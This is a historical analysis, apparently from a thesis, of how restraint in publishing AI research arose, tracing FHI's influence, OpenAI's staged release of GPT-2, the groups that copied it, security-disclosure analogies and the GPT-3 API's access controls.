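In August 2016 Ian Goodfellow, then a well-known researcher at OpenAI, wrote on Quora that the most important issue in AI safety was malicious use by humans. He wrote that people already used simple AI to defeat the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, and that targeted assassinations would differ only in degree. This is the earliest use of the phrase "malicious use of AI" that Shevlane found for *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with people in AI research. Goodfellow was criticizing people who talked mainly about superintelligence, and he called their view "dangerously limited".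 The idea therefore appeared at OpenAI partly as an objection to the kind of worry Bostrom had made famous.

FHI soon took up the subject. On 19 and 20 February 2017, Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired a workshop in Oxford called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". The 36 listed participants included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of OpenAI and three people from DeepMind. Several others worked in computer security, including the Cambridge professor Ross Anderson and Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Guy Collyer of the Organization for Global Biorisk Reduction was also listed.

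On the first day, specialists gave talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, and small groups then discussed possible attacks and defences. On the second day, some participants voted on which measures seemed useful and practical. The meeting followed the Chatham House rule, which lets people report what was said but not who said it, so readers of the published account cannot tell whether a philosopher, a security engineer or someone from OpenAI first suggested applying a particular practice to AI.

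A year later the workshop led to a long report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). It listed its 26 authors in order of contribution. Seven gave FHI as an affiliation and four the Cambridge centre. Three worked at OpenAI: Clark, who was third on the list, Michael Page and Amodei. The report covered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, such as automated phishing, swarms of small drones and faked video. It left out superintelligence and the main concern of Bostrom's openness paper, the danger that competing developers would neglect safety.

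The paper asked whether AI researchers should sometimes withhold a finding or delay its publication. Its stated aim was to start a discussion, not to propose a specific solution. Its first precedent was coordinated disclosure in computer security. It also cited biologists' debate about gain-of-function research as a model of "the kind of discussion we see as healthy and necessary". It recommended that AI researchers have a similar debate, but did not claim that biologists had found the right answer.

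Brundage and colleagues suggested several arrangements for further study. Researchers could assess the risks before publishing in sensitive areas, or share some results only with organizations that had good security and ethical standards. A developer could also offer what would now be called API access. That idea came from ordinary business, where companies already sold image recognition and similar services this way. Brundage and colleagues wondered how long it would work as computing power and expertise spread.

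They also acknowledged drawbacks. They wrote that AI researchers who withheld results at the time usually did so to protect intellectual property. They warned developers not to cite misuse as an excuse for secrecy when the real motive was competition, and asked anyone who adopted a less open policy to explain it publicly. They expected capable attackers to steal code that developers withheld, and they thought the history of export controls on cryptography mostly showed what to avoid. In an appendix, they asked what the equivalent of a patch would be for an AI system but did not answer.

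### The case for calling FHI a broker

The malicious-use report is the best evidence so far that FHI acted as a broker, bringing ideas from computer security and biology into AI. FHI helped arrange for people from those fields to meet OpenAI's staff, and one of its researchers led the writing. One of the report's four main recommendations was to find best practices in fields with more experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security, and apply them to AI. The section on openness discusses exploits, disclosure and dual use but does not use Bostrom's terms "information hazard" or "unilateralist's curse", as one would expect if the report was passing on other people's ideas.

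Clark and Amodei had also attended the workshop and helped to write the report, and Brundage moved to OpenAI later in 2018. The claim that FHI's work influenced OpenAI therefore easily passes the hoop test of showing that the decision-makers knew the ideas.

The main objection is that OpenAI may not have needed a broker. Any experienced programmer could have told its staff about coordinated disclosure, and three of the report's authors, Eckersley and Endgame's Bobby Filar and Hyrum Anderson, came from the security world. Goodfellow had been writing about malicious use six months before the workshop. Shevlane adds that some people at OpenAI had already been thinking about the problems of publishing openly when the report came out. It is also unclear which way the ideas travelled, since three of the report's authors worked at OpenAI and FHI may have learned as much from OpenAI as OpenAI did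 from FHI.

FHI would also share any credit with two other institutes. The Cambridge centre supplied the workshop's other chair, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence helped to organize it. All three had close ties to the existential-risk community, so their involvement is stronger evidence of that community's influence than of FHI's alone.

A modest version of the broker reading is still more convincing. Many people knew how security researchers disclose flaws, and many had followed the bird flu dispute, but few had written at length about what either meant for publishing AI research. FHI and its partners did so before there was a crisis, and gave OpenAI a set of options that OpenAI had helped draw up and could cite. OpenAI's staff could probably have produced something similar alone, though perhaps later and with less outside support. This suggests that FHI sped up and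 shaped release restraint but did not originate it.

### The OpenAI Charter

In April 2018, two months after the malicious-use report, OpenAI published a charter of its principles. OpenAI wrote that it was publishing most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. According to Shevlane, no other prominent AI laboratory was making this argument publicly at the time. OpenAI quoted the sentence about reduced publishing ten months later, when it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2.

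The sentence is a forecast and commits OpenAI to very little. It does not specify which dangers would justify withholding something, who would decide, or how long it would be withheld. Altman's proposed bylaw of November 2015 was stricter, since it at least gave the decision to the board.

The malicious-use report cannot have given OpenAI the general idea of publishing less, because Sutskever and Brockman had both expressed it in 2016. It may have changed the reason for doing so. In 2016 Sutskever had written only about a sudden leap to superintelligence, whereas the Charter refers to both safety and "security", the subject of the report three OpenAI employees had just helped write. This is suggestive, but "security" is too common a word to prove much. The Charter's promise to keep sharing safety research matches FHI's views more closely, since Bostrom had made the same exception. It is also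 an easy promise for a company to make, because safety research is less useful to competitors.

OpenAI's founders had also been discussing less noble reasons for secrecy. In July 2017 Musk sent Sutskever and Brockman a news story about China's ambitions in AI. He predicted that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and called this perhaps "another reason to change course", without saying what the change would be. Brockman agreed completely. On 31 January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, warned Musk that OpenAI could not afford to compete seriously with Google. He wrote that continuing to do research in the open might just help Google for free, since Google could copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale. The next day Musk forwarded the message to Sutskever and Brockman, commenting that Karpathy was "exactly right".

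These messages show that OpenAI's leaders had a competitive reason to publish less only ten weeks before they announced a safety reason. They do not show that competition produced the clause in the Charter. Karpathy wrote mainly about money, and Musk left OpenAI's board in February, although Altman sent him a draft of the Charter on 2 April and he replied that it sounded fine. Either reason alone may well have been enough for the decision. The safety reason probably came first, because Sutskever gave it in January 2016, when OpenAI had just started and had little for Google to copy.

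### Two statements from outside FHI

Two other organizations took positions on withholding AI research in 2018. In November the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, announced that it would keep most of its new research private. Its director, Nate Soares, explained that results would stay inside MIRI unless its staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. He worried that some of MIRI's ideas might help others build powerful AI sooner. He also wanted researchers to be able to follow a line of thought without constantly asking whether it would be safe to publish.

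MIRI's policy was far stricter than the Charter, and it applied immediately. Researchers now needed a reason to publish, where they would usually have needed a reason to withhold. Worry about existential risk explains the policy much better than ordinary company risk management does, since MIRI had no product, no customers and no large competitor to keep ahead of.

It is less clear that FHI deserves any credit. Yudkowsky had co-founded MIRI in 2000, five years before FHI opened, and MIRI's policy went further than anything Bostrom had recommended. This suggests that the existential-risk community could have arrived at release restraint without FHI. The evidence is limited, however, because the two groups were not independent. Yudkowsky had written two chapters for the 2008 book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited, and they had been exchanging ideas for years.

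The University of Montreal launched the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence in December 2018, after consulting members of the public as well as experts. Its prudence principle recommends restricting open access to an AI system if misuse is very likely and would endanger public health or safety. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that this conflicts with another of the Declaration's principles, that AI research "should remain open and accessible to all".

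The requirement that misuse be very likely sets the Declaration apart from existential-risk thinking. A developer who followed it would withhold a voice-imitation program that criminals were almost certain to use against emergency services, but could publish a system with a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe. People who worry about extinction usually think that even a small chance of something so bad justifies precautions, so they would object to publishing the second system. The drafters could have read the malicious-use report, which had been out for ten months, but their principle looks more like ordinary public-health caution than anything Bostrom or Alexander had written.

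## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019, ten months after predicting in its Charter that it would publish less, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). It held back the full model and published only a version less than a tenth of its size. It released two larger versions over the following months and the full model on 5 November.

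GPT-2 predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages and found that it could continue a prompt for a page or more. In the best-known sample, it turned a two-sentence prompt about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes into a news article that quoted an invented biologist from the University of La Paz. Other samples were repetitive or described fires burning under water, and getting a good one usually took a few tries. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam as the misuses the laboratory feared.

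### Inside OpenAI, 2018 to early 2019

The fullest account of the decision is in Shevlane's thesis. He interviewed several people at OpenAI and gave most of them pseudonyms. Cameron was a senior member of staff, and Robin worked on the policy team, which studied the social effects of AI.

Cameron said that staff spent 2018 experimenting with early versions of GPT-2. They asked each other whether they had made "deep fakes for text" and whether they should worry about it. Nobody was sure, including Cameron. Some people told him not to release the model before the US midterm elections of November 2018. Another interviewee at OpenAI mentioned the misinformation that had spread on Facebook around the elections of 2016 and 2018.

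The model improved as training continued. Around December or January, Cameron used it in an airport to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and about the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting. He posted samples for his colleagues and told them which had come out on the first try, which he thought alarmed people much more.

Cameron also said that withholding the model was partly "a symbolic thing". He expected AI to keep improving quickly. He thought that if researchers did not start changing their publication norms while the danger still seemed like a joke, they would not be ready in five years, when it would be very important. Robin agreed that there was "some symbolism".

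On 29 January 2019, Google researchers published a blog post about a related system, Transformer-XL, that listed writing long, realistic articles among its exciting potential uses. Cameron assumed that Google would release its work in the usual way, and concluded that OpenAI should go public first and frame the subject. OpenAI announced GPT-2 sixteen days after Google's post.

These motives explain different parts of what OpenAI did. The midterms were a reason not to publish in the autumn of 2018, but they had been over for three months when OpenAI announced GPT-2. Fear that Google would release a similar model explains the timing of the announcement, but not the decision to withhold the weights, which such a release would have made pointless. Only the alarm at the samples and the wish to set a precedent explain that decision.

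Cameron was interviewed at least partly in 2020 and Robin in 2021. By then OpenAI was selling access to GPT-2's successor, and both had reason to remember the decision as farsighted. Some of what they said can be checked against OpenAI's announcement, which named Brexit and Miley Cyrus among the topics GPT-2 handled well. The announcement also called the decision an experiment and predicted that AI researchers would eventually have to deal with publication norms, so the wish to set a precedent existed at the time. The warnings about the midterms rest on memory alone. Cameron's remark about framing the subject before Google could is easier to believe because it is not very flattering.

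Shevlane was not neutral either. While writing the thesis, he worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of FHI, and he joined DeepMind in 2022 after finishing a draft. He would probably have noticed any FHI influence on the decision and had little reason to leave it out. Yet neither Cameron nor Robin mentions FHI, Bostrom or information hazards in the passages he quotes about the decision.

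### The February announcement

OpenAI published the smallest GPT-2 model, some of the code and a paper describing GPT-2. It did not release the training data, the training code or the larger models' weights. In Bostrom's terms, it released the idea hazard and withheld the data hazard. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, thought the idea mattered more. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), he wrote that the hard part of developing a technology is generally showing that a problem can be solved at all.

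OpenAI called its approach an "experiment in responsible disclosure". The phrase comes from software security. Microsoft had dropped it in 2010, which suggests that OpenAI's staff may have picked it up secondhand, though plenty of people still used it. OpenAI did not adopt the procedure that goes with the phrase. It had no software maker to warn and no patch to wait for, and it set no publication date. It promised only to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months.

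In the announcement, OpenAI also mentioned biotechnology and cybersecurity as fields with long-running debates about responsible publication, but it did not take a particular rule from either. The malicious-use report had cited the same two fields in much the same way a year earlier.

Three of the announcement's seven authors, Jack Clark, Dario Amodei and Miles Brundage, had helped to write that report. A fourth, Ilya Sutskever, had written the 2016 email about becoming less open. Brundage had left FHI only six months earlier. The day after the announcement, Howard wrote that Brundage was "heavily involved in the decision around the model release". Howard did not work at OpenAI, but Brundage's name came first on OpenAI's update in May. OpenAI thanked eleven people for comments on drafts, including Allan Dafoe of FHI and the law professor Rebecca Crootof, who had both helped to write the malicious-use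 report.

The people who made the decision had therefore encountered FHI's ideas. However, people who comment on a draft announcement have more influence over its wording than over the decision, and the announcement does not use the terms "information hazard" or "unilateralist's curse".

One passage comes close to the second idea. OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2 and publish their copies, but believed its strategy "limits the initial set of organizations" that might do so. If fewer organizations can publish a copy, it is less likely that any of them will. This is the reasoning behind the unilateralist's curse, although anyone could have reached it by thinking briefly about copycats.

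### Nine months of releases and copies

| 2019 | OpenAI's releases | What others did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | |
| May | 355 million parameters | The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announce a similar model, Grover, but do not publish the largest version |
| June | | Connor Leahy, a student in Germany, says he has copied the full GPT-2, then decides not to publish it |
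| August | 774 million parameters (20 August) | Two students at Brown University publish a copy of the full model (22 August) |
| September | | Salesforce publishes CTRL, with 1.6 billion parameters; Grover's makers publish their largest version |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion parameters, the full model | |

OpenAI did not use the term "staged release" until May. In February it had said nothing about publishing the larger models later. But its final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), describes staged release as though it had been the policy from the start. OpenAI may have had the plan privately in February, but it is at least as likely that the staff worked it out as they went along and later presented it as the original plan.

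Between releases, OpenAI watched for signs of misuse on online forums where people had previously organized disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, but the participants seemed to know little about AI, and the talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues believed that media attention after the February announcement had prompted the talk. Bostrom called this an attention hazard, and OpenAI had created it by publicly explaining why the model was dangerous.

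OpenAI also gave four research groups access to the larger models. Cornell University studied whether people believed the generated text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon examined the model's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detection. Partners who received a model signed an agreement restricting its use. OpenAI's staff found these agreements slow to negotiate and published a standard version for other laboratories.

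Howard estimated the cost of training a copy of GPT-2. OpenAI's previous model had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, and GPT-2 was about ten times larger, so he assumed it would need eighty. A rented server with eight processors cost $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month. Ten servers would cost roughly $50,000, and trial and error might double that. Someone willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight processors for around $20,000.

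The people who copied GPT-2 gave Shevlane a wide range of cost figures. Leahy thought he had used about $43,000 of computing. The Brown students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, used $500,000 of computing, but they trained ten models and the first was the best. Gokaslan thought a patient person could make a copy for less than $10,000.

None of them had to pay these sums, because a Google team that promoted the company's AI chips gave them free computing. According to Gokaslan, the team wanted more published work showing that its chips could train large models easily, which was harder on NVIDIA's chips at the time. This commercial interest worked against OpenAI's restraint. The team asked the Brown students to release their model quietly because it did not want headlines about Google handing out dangerous computing power.

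Grover's makers had a model comparable to the full GPT-2 by late May, about three and a half months after the announcement. Just over six months after the announcement, the Brown students released the first copy that anyone could download. It performed slightly worse than the full GPT-2 but better than the version OpenAI had released two days earlier. Shevlane estimates that withholding GPT-2 delayed public access to something similar by four to seven months.

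### Why some people held back and others did not

Leahy's case is the clearest example of an argument changing a release decision. A self-described "curious hacker", he assumed OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed and spent about 200 hours on his copy of GPT-2. In June he announced he would publish it unless someone changed his mind.

Jack Clark of OpenAI called Leahy and explained how people might misuse the model, using Russia's disinformation during its annexation of Crimea as an example. Leahy took this seriously but still leaned towards publishing. He then spoke to Buck, a researcher at MIRI, whose work he admired. Buck told him that publishing GPT-2 probably wouldn't do much harm. But Buck was worried about much more powerful future systems, whose makers might need time to make them safe, and thought GPT-2 was a chance to establish that a laboratory could take that time. Leahy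 changed his mind at once, because he did not want to become famous as the first person to break such a norm.

This is nearly conclusive evidence of influence. Leahy had publicly stated his intention, heard two arguments in turn, and reversed himself after the second. He also wrote about the decision at the time, so the evidence does not rest only on what he later told Shevlane. But the argument came from MIRI, not FHI, so it is evidence for the influence of the wider existential-risk community. The stakes were also low, because Leahy's copy turned out to be considerably weaker than he had thought.

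Companies held back for several reasons. Hugging Face, which made a chatbot, trained its own version of GPT-2 and waited for OpenAI to release the larger models first. An employee told Shevlane that going first would have been unfair because the company had borrowed so much from OpenAI. The Israeli company AI21 thought people were exaggerating the danger of fake news but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect. NVIDIA published the code for a model with 8.3 billion parameters but not its weights. Cameron, who did not work there, said the company wanted to avoid bad publicity. OpenAI's example is the only link between these decisions and FHI, and courtesy and concern for reputation explain them well enough.

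Gokaslan and Cohen published because they wanted to show that an attacker could easily copy GPT-2 and that withholding it therefore protected nobody. Before publishing, Salesforce consulted the Partnership on AI, whose staff supplied a list of questions about possible harms but did not recommend publication. Salesforce's researchers answered the questions but told Shevlane that their answers were confidential.

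In August OpenAI said it had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible". It was difficult because any one of those groups could end the restraint for all of them, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Nobody had publicly released a model as large as the full GPT-2 at that point, but the Brown students did so two days later.

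OpenAI also caused some of the copying by giving so few people access. Rowan Zellers, who led the work on Grover, told Shevlane that OpenAI had offered his colleagues only a limited demonstration of one of the smaller unreleased models. They decided they could not do useful research with it and built their own. The Brown students had also wanted to study GPT-2 and made a copy when they could not get the original.

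### The charges of hype and futility

Many researchers thought that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract attention. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof 2019) reports that some suggested OpenAI should rename itself "ClosedAI". Others were angry that journalists had tried the model before scientists could. They worried that exaggerated claims would lead to disappointment and then to cuts in research funding.

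GPT-2 was a larger version of an existing design, and how much it improved on earlier models depended on the test. One researcher joked that it must be dangerous because it had beaten the previous record for predicting words in Wikipedia articles by 0.8 points. In The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, the Stanford student Eric Zelikman cited a more impressive result from LAMBADA, a harder test in which a model must use a long passage to predict a missing word. GPT-2 reduced the error score from 99 to 8.6, while people score between 1 and 2. But it increased the share of words predicted exactly only from 59 to 63 percent.

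However, GPT-2's text could be persuasive. Researchers at Cornell found that 72 percent of one group of readers considered its articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles. A person had first selected the better samples, as a propagandist probably would.

OpenAI had admitted in February that it was not sure its decision was right. It wanted attention from outside the field because it was also asking governments to monitor the effects of AI. Robin told Shevlane that researchers could help decide what to publish but could not solve the problem of misuse by themselves. Cameron said that OpenAI had expected a hostile reaction and had known it was "gonna be awful".

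The hype charge is hard to dismiss entirely. OpenAI was raising money in 2019 as it moved away from being a nonprofit, and withholding the model clearly brought it more publicity. But a precedent has to be noticed to have any effect, so a sincere OpenAI would also have wanted attention. Its later behaviour is better evidence of its motives. It spent months negotiating with partners and monitoring forums, which drew few headlines, and in 2021 it staged the release of an image model called CLIP for what Robin described as basically the same reasons. Publicity was probably welcome and perhaps one of the motives, but it does not explain this work very well.

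Critics also argued that withholding GPT-2 was futile. A professor at New York University told the press that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results in a month or two. The Gradient's essay, which defended OpenAI, also expected a copy within a few months. OpenAI had acknowledged in advance that others could reproduce its results. It said it wanted to give researchers more time for discussion, and the delay lasted longer than the critics had predicted.

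Whether the delay protected anyone is less clear. Howard expected the worst misuse to come from a foreign government trying to influence an election, and such a government could easily spend $100,000 on its own model. OpenAI could not monitor groups like that well, and the amateurs it could monitor did not seem capable of much harm. OpenAI did not find misuse, which could mean that the restraint worked. But the smaller models had been available for months by then, so the danger had probably been lower than OpenAI feared.

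When OpenAI released the full model in November, it gave several reasons. It had found no strong evidence of misuse. Readers rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the version already available, 6.91 out of 10 compared with 6.72. OpenAI also acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, but said it had kept to its original plan to provide a complete test case. Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the copies had contributed to the decision. The evidence against release included the Middlebury researchers' finding that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacy, jihadism and other causes.

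### Both sides borrowed from computer security

Much of this argument had already taken place over software flaws. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) found that both OpenAI and its critics had taken concepts and conclusions from that earlier debate. OpenAI spoke of responsible disclosure. Zellers argued that attackers would build their own models anyway, that studying an attack helps people defend against it, and that secrecy is a poor form of security. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first said such models were not dangerous. When he published CTRL, he said they were, and that this was a reason to share them, as in information security.

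Gokaslan complained that OpenAI was waiting many months, when researchers often delay publishing a software flaw for only about a month. His figure was low, but OpenAI waited much longer than even Project Zero's 90 days. Howard, who was undecided about the release, compared publishing without warning to a zero-day attack, which exploits a flaw before anyone has had time to prepare.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI researchers should not rely on these comparisons. To judge whether publishing something makes people safer, they compared how much it helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Publication helps attackers most if they could use the information but could not have discovered it themselves. It helps defenders if they did not already know about the danger, an effective defence exists, and they can put it in place cheaply.

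Publishing software flaws tends to help defenders more than attackers, mainly because the software's makers can usually patch them. The balance is much worse in other fields. In the 1960s, publishing how to enrich uranium would have helped countries build bombs but not better bunkers. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. He was following his field's customs, but locksmiths called him irresponsible because the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system.

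Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse often resembles the lock problem because it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Warning the public about fake text may lead people to stop believing true information as well.

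A program that detects machine-written text might serve as a kind of patch. Zellers's team had shown that Grover was good at recognizing its own articles. But when the researchers used the detector to filter out the articles it could recognize, the remaining ones were harder to catch, and an attacker with the same detector could do this too. Detectors also make too many mistakes to be used on their own. OpenAI's was about 95 percent accurate. If 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-written and the detector is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds, it will catch 95 of the machine-written posts but also flag 495 that people wrote. More than four in five of the flagged posts will therefore be human-written. OpenAI thought a usable detector would need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate.

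Shevlane and Dafoe also replied to the argument that withholding is pointless if someone else will soon publish the same thing. They advised researchers to ignore this possibility and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. If each laboratory publishes because it expects the others to, the research comes out even if they would all have preferred that nobody published it. But this advice does not help a laboratory that holds back alone, as OpenAI found in August.

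They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would. They did not count the other benefits of open science. They were not independent of the people they were writing about, since Dafoe had commented on OpenAI's announcement, and Clark and Brundage commented on their paper. But they traced the debate's main concepts to computer security instead of FHI, where they both worked, which makes that finding more credible.

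### Scoring the four explanations

| | Future of Humanity Institute | Software security | Dual-use biology | Company risk management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | Fits: OpenAI's staff knew FHI's ideas, and no serious misuse had occurred | Poor fit: nobody had found a specific flaw | Partial fit: a striking result, but no outside objection before the decision | Partial fit: OpenAI was seeking investment, but GPT-2 was fairly cheap and not for sale |
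| **Vocabulary** | Absent from the announcement | Fits: "responsible disclosure" | Weak fit: one mention of biotechnology | Unknown without private messages |
| **Who acted first** | Fits: a fairly small laboratory with personal ties to FHI | Poor fit: no sign that security staff led the decision | Poor fit: GPT-2 had no special use in biology | Poor fit for OpenAI; better for NVIDIA |
| **Form of restraint** | Partial fit: OpenAI withheld files and shared safety research, but published the idea | Partial fit: some partners had early access, but nobody could supply a patch | Good fit: OpenAI withheld details and gave access to approved researchers | Poor fit: OpenAI did not charge for access |
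| **When it ended** | Fits: others had published the equivalent | Partial fit: full publication, but with no fixed date and no fix | Partial fit: OpenAI judged the risk acceptable, without independent reviewers | Fits: others had released similar models |

The last row deserves less weight than the others, because FHI's ideas and commercial caution lead to much the same prediction there. Leaving Bostrom's openness paper out of the FHI column's predictions also somewhat favors the FHI explanation.

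OpenAI defended its decision mostly in terms taken from software security. It may well have picked them up from the malicious-use report, in which case FHI would deserve some credit for passing them on. The wording is weaker evidence of OpenAI's motives, since its staff could have chosen the comparison after deciding to withhold the model.

The form of the release owed less to other fields. OpenAI had already trained GPT-2 in four sizes, so it could easily publish the smallest first and watch the results. Software flaws and viruses have no smaller versions that could be published first. The agreements with partners most resemble the controlled access that the American biosecurity board had wanted for the bird flu papers in 2011, but there is no sign that OpenAI copied that plan, and giving trusted people access first is a fairly obvious idea.

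The decision to withhold the model is the strongest evidence for FHI's influence. Anyone who had followed the news about Facebook could have been alarmed by the samples. But OpenAI also wanted to practise on a fairly harmless model so that researchers would be ready for a dangerous one in five years, which is harder to explain by software security, biology or commercial caution. This reasoning fits the existential-risk community's habit of planning for much more powerful AI, and the same argument persuaded Leahy. However, OpenAI's leaders had been thinking this way since at least January 2016, well before Brundage joined them. FHI probably made the decision easier by helping to prepare the arguments about misuse and by training one of the people who applied them, but the evidence does not show that OpenAI would have published the full model in February 2019 without FHI.

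## Company control of models at Google and in the GPT-3 API

Commercial motives explain little about how OpenAI released GPT-2, which was fairly cheap to train and which the company did not sell. They explain much more about GPT-3, which became OpenAI's first product in June 2020, and about Google, which had a search business to protect.

### What company risk management predicts

Ordinary company risk management covers four concerns that are much older than AI. A company tries to limit the chance that customers, victims or regulators will take it to court. It protects its reputation. It keeps trade secrets so that competitors have to pay for their own research. It also keeps control of what it sells so that it can charge for it, change it and cut off customers who break the rules.

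A decision that is good for profit, such as keeping a model's weights private, is often also the cautious one. Whittlestone and Ovadya observed in 2019 that few laboratories always published everything needed to run their systems, and that their reasons for withholding material were often practical and commercial.

Commercial motives and caution sometimes favour different decisions. Only the commercial motive favours hiding harmless information that competitors would like to have, such as how many processors a company used. Caution favours withholding a dangerous product even when customers would buy it. If a rival releases something similar, the company loses more business by holding back, whether or not the danger has changed.

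Withholding a dangerous product doesn't clearly show that a company is putting the public first, because a scandal would cost the company money too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a chatbot would earn a company $10 million but have a 5 percent chance of doing $1 billion of harm to the public. The expected harm is $50 million. If the company would pay for 30 percent of any harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, its own expected cost is $15 million. That is more than the $10 million it would earn, so even a company that considered only its profits would hold the chatbot back, as a public-spirited developer would.

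Then a rival launches a chatbot, and staying out of the market would cost the company another $30 million in lost business. Releasing is now worth $40 million to the company, so it releases. The public-spirited developer still holds back because it counts the full $50 million of harm, unless the rival's chatbot would do the same harm anyway.

### GPT-3, from internal tool to product

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. A user could often get it to do a new task just by describing the task and giving a few examples.

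Cameron, the senior OpenAI employee who told Shevlane about the GPT-2 decision, also described how the API began. Around January 2020, OpenAI's researchers built a service that let their colleagues try GPT-3 easily, because they had noticed they learned more about a model when more people used it. Staff soon realized the service might be good enough to sell. Cameron said OpenAI had "a slight incentive to try and make some money" and that doing so would help its relationship with Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. He did not mention misuse in this part of his account. Robin, who worked on policy, instead saw the API as a way to follow up on "unfinished business from GPT-2".

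Concern about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range of abilities that people have, affected the research paper instead. Cameron said that GPT-3 existed for a long time before OpenAI published the paper in May 2020, and that OpenAI delayed it partly because of this concern. The staff also tried to make the paper dull. They filled it with graphs, gave little prominence to samples of GPT-3's writing and did not announce it on OpenAI's blog.

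Delaying publication also keeps a method from competitors, so caution may not have been the only motive. But Cameron described the delay as a disadvantage, since another laboratory might have published first. He did not boast about it, saying that a delay of a few months "doesn't really count". The delay is the part of GPT-3's history that best fits the existential-risk community's ideas, though Cameron did not trace it to FHI.

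The GPT-3 product then drew much of the attention that OpenAI's researchers had wanted to avoid, since the company needed publicity to sell it. Shevlane found that searches for GPT-3 peaked in the week of 19 July, nearly two months after the paper came out, when early users were posting demonstrations of the model writing software.

OpenAI (2020) gave three public reasons for offering an API instead of publishing the models. Revenue from the API would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were too large for most organizations to run, so an API would let smaller businesses use them. An API would also make it easier to respond to misuse, because OpenAI could change or withdraw access later.

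OpenAI's public explanation listed money first, which is close to what Cameron said privately, so there is little sign of rationalization. The explanation left out Microsoft but hardly disguised the commercial motive. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) pointed out that OpenAI had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell the technology. OpenAI could reasonably answer that it would cut off customers who misused the API.

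OpenAI reviewed each application before launch, asking how open-ended it was and who would use it. It banned harassment, spam and deception, and later political uses and adult content. In April 2021, OpenAI found through its monitoring that players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children, and it told the game's makers to add a filter. Players complained that the filter also caught innocent phrases such as "8-year-old laptop".

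OpenAI's monitoring had limits. In the summer of 2020 a student named Liam Porr used GPT-3 to write self-help posts, one of which reached the top of the forum Hacker News. He stopped after two weeks by choice, not because OpenAI noticed. Nothing in the text marked it as misuse, because the deception was in not telling readers that GPT-3 had written it.

These rules may have put caution ahead of profit, since they turned away paying customers, but a company that feared bad headlines about its product would have written many of the same rules. Other controls protected the business more directly. By default, the API showed users only the model's five most likely choices for the next piece of text, presumably to make it harder to train a copy on GPT-3's output.

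Shevlane interpreted the API as a way of governing a risky model, but he allowed that it might have "primarily emerged as a business strategy", with protection against misuse as a bonus. Cameron's account supports the view that the API began as a business strategy, though fear of misuse probably did more to shape its rules. FHI's influence isn't needed to explain either the API's origin or its rules, since even the malicious-use report had taken the idea of API access from ordinary business.

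Control through the API lasted much longer than the restraint around GPT-2 because GPT-3 was so expensive to copy. Connor Leahy, who had decided not to publish his copy of GPT-2, now wanted an open version of GPT-3 that researchers could study. He and other volunteers at EleutherAI could not get enough computing power from Google. A former Bitcoin-mining company then offered its hardware, but a global chip shortage delayed the company's orders. By February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, EleutherAI had published a model roughly a ninth of GPT-3's size.

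Other companies copied OpenAI's business instead. Cohere in Canada and AI21 in Israel trained similar models, sold access to them and adopted very similar rules. Shevlane noticed that in AI21's terms of use, the company's own name often linked to OpenAI's charter, which is strong evidence of copying. A release norm was spreading between companies through their terms of service. Robin said that OpenAI had made its documentation public partly to influence how people thought about governing language models.

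### Google's reviews before ChatGPT

Google was restricting some of its AI work before OpenAI announced GPT-2, so it was not following OpenAI's example. Google's white paper *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance* says that the company generally shared its research but first reviewed the risk of abuse. ETCentric's *Google’s AI White Paper Calls for Self-Regulation, Not Laws* (2019) covered the white paper on 5 February, nine days before OpenAI's announcement.

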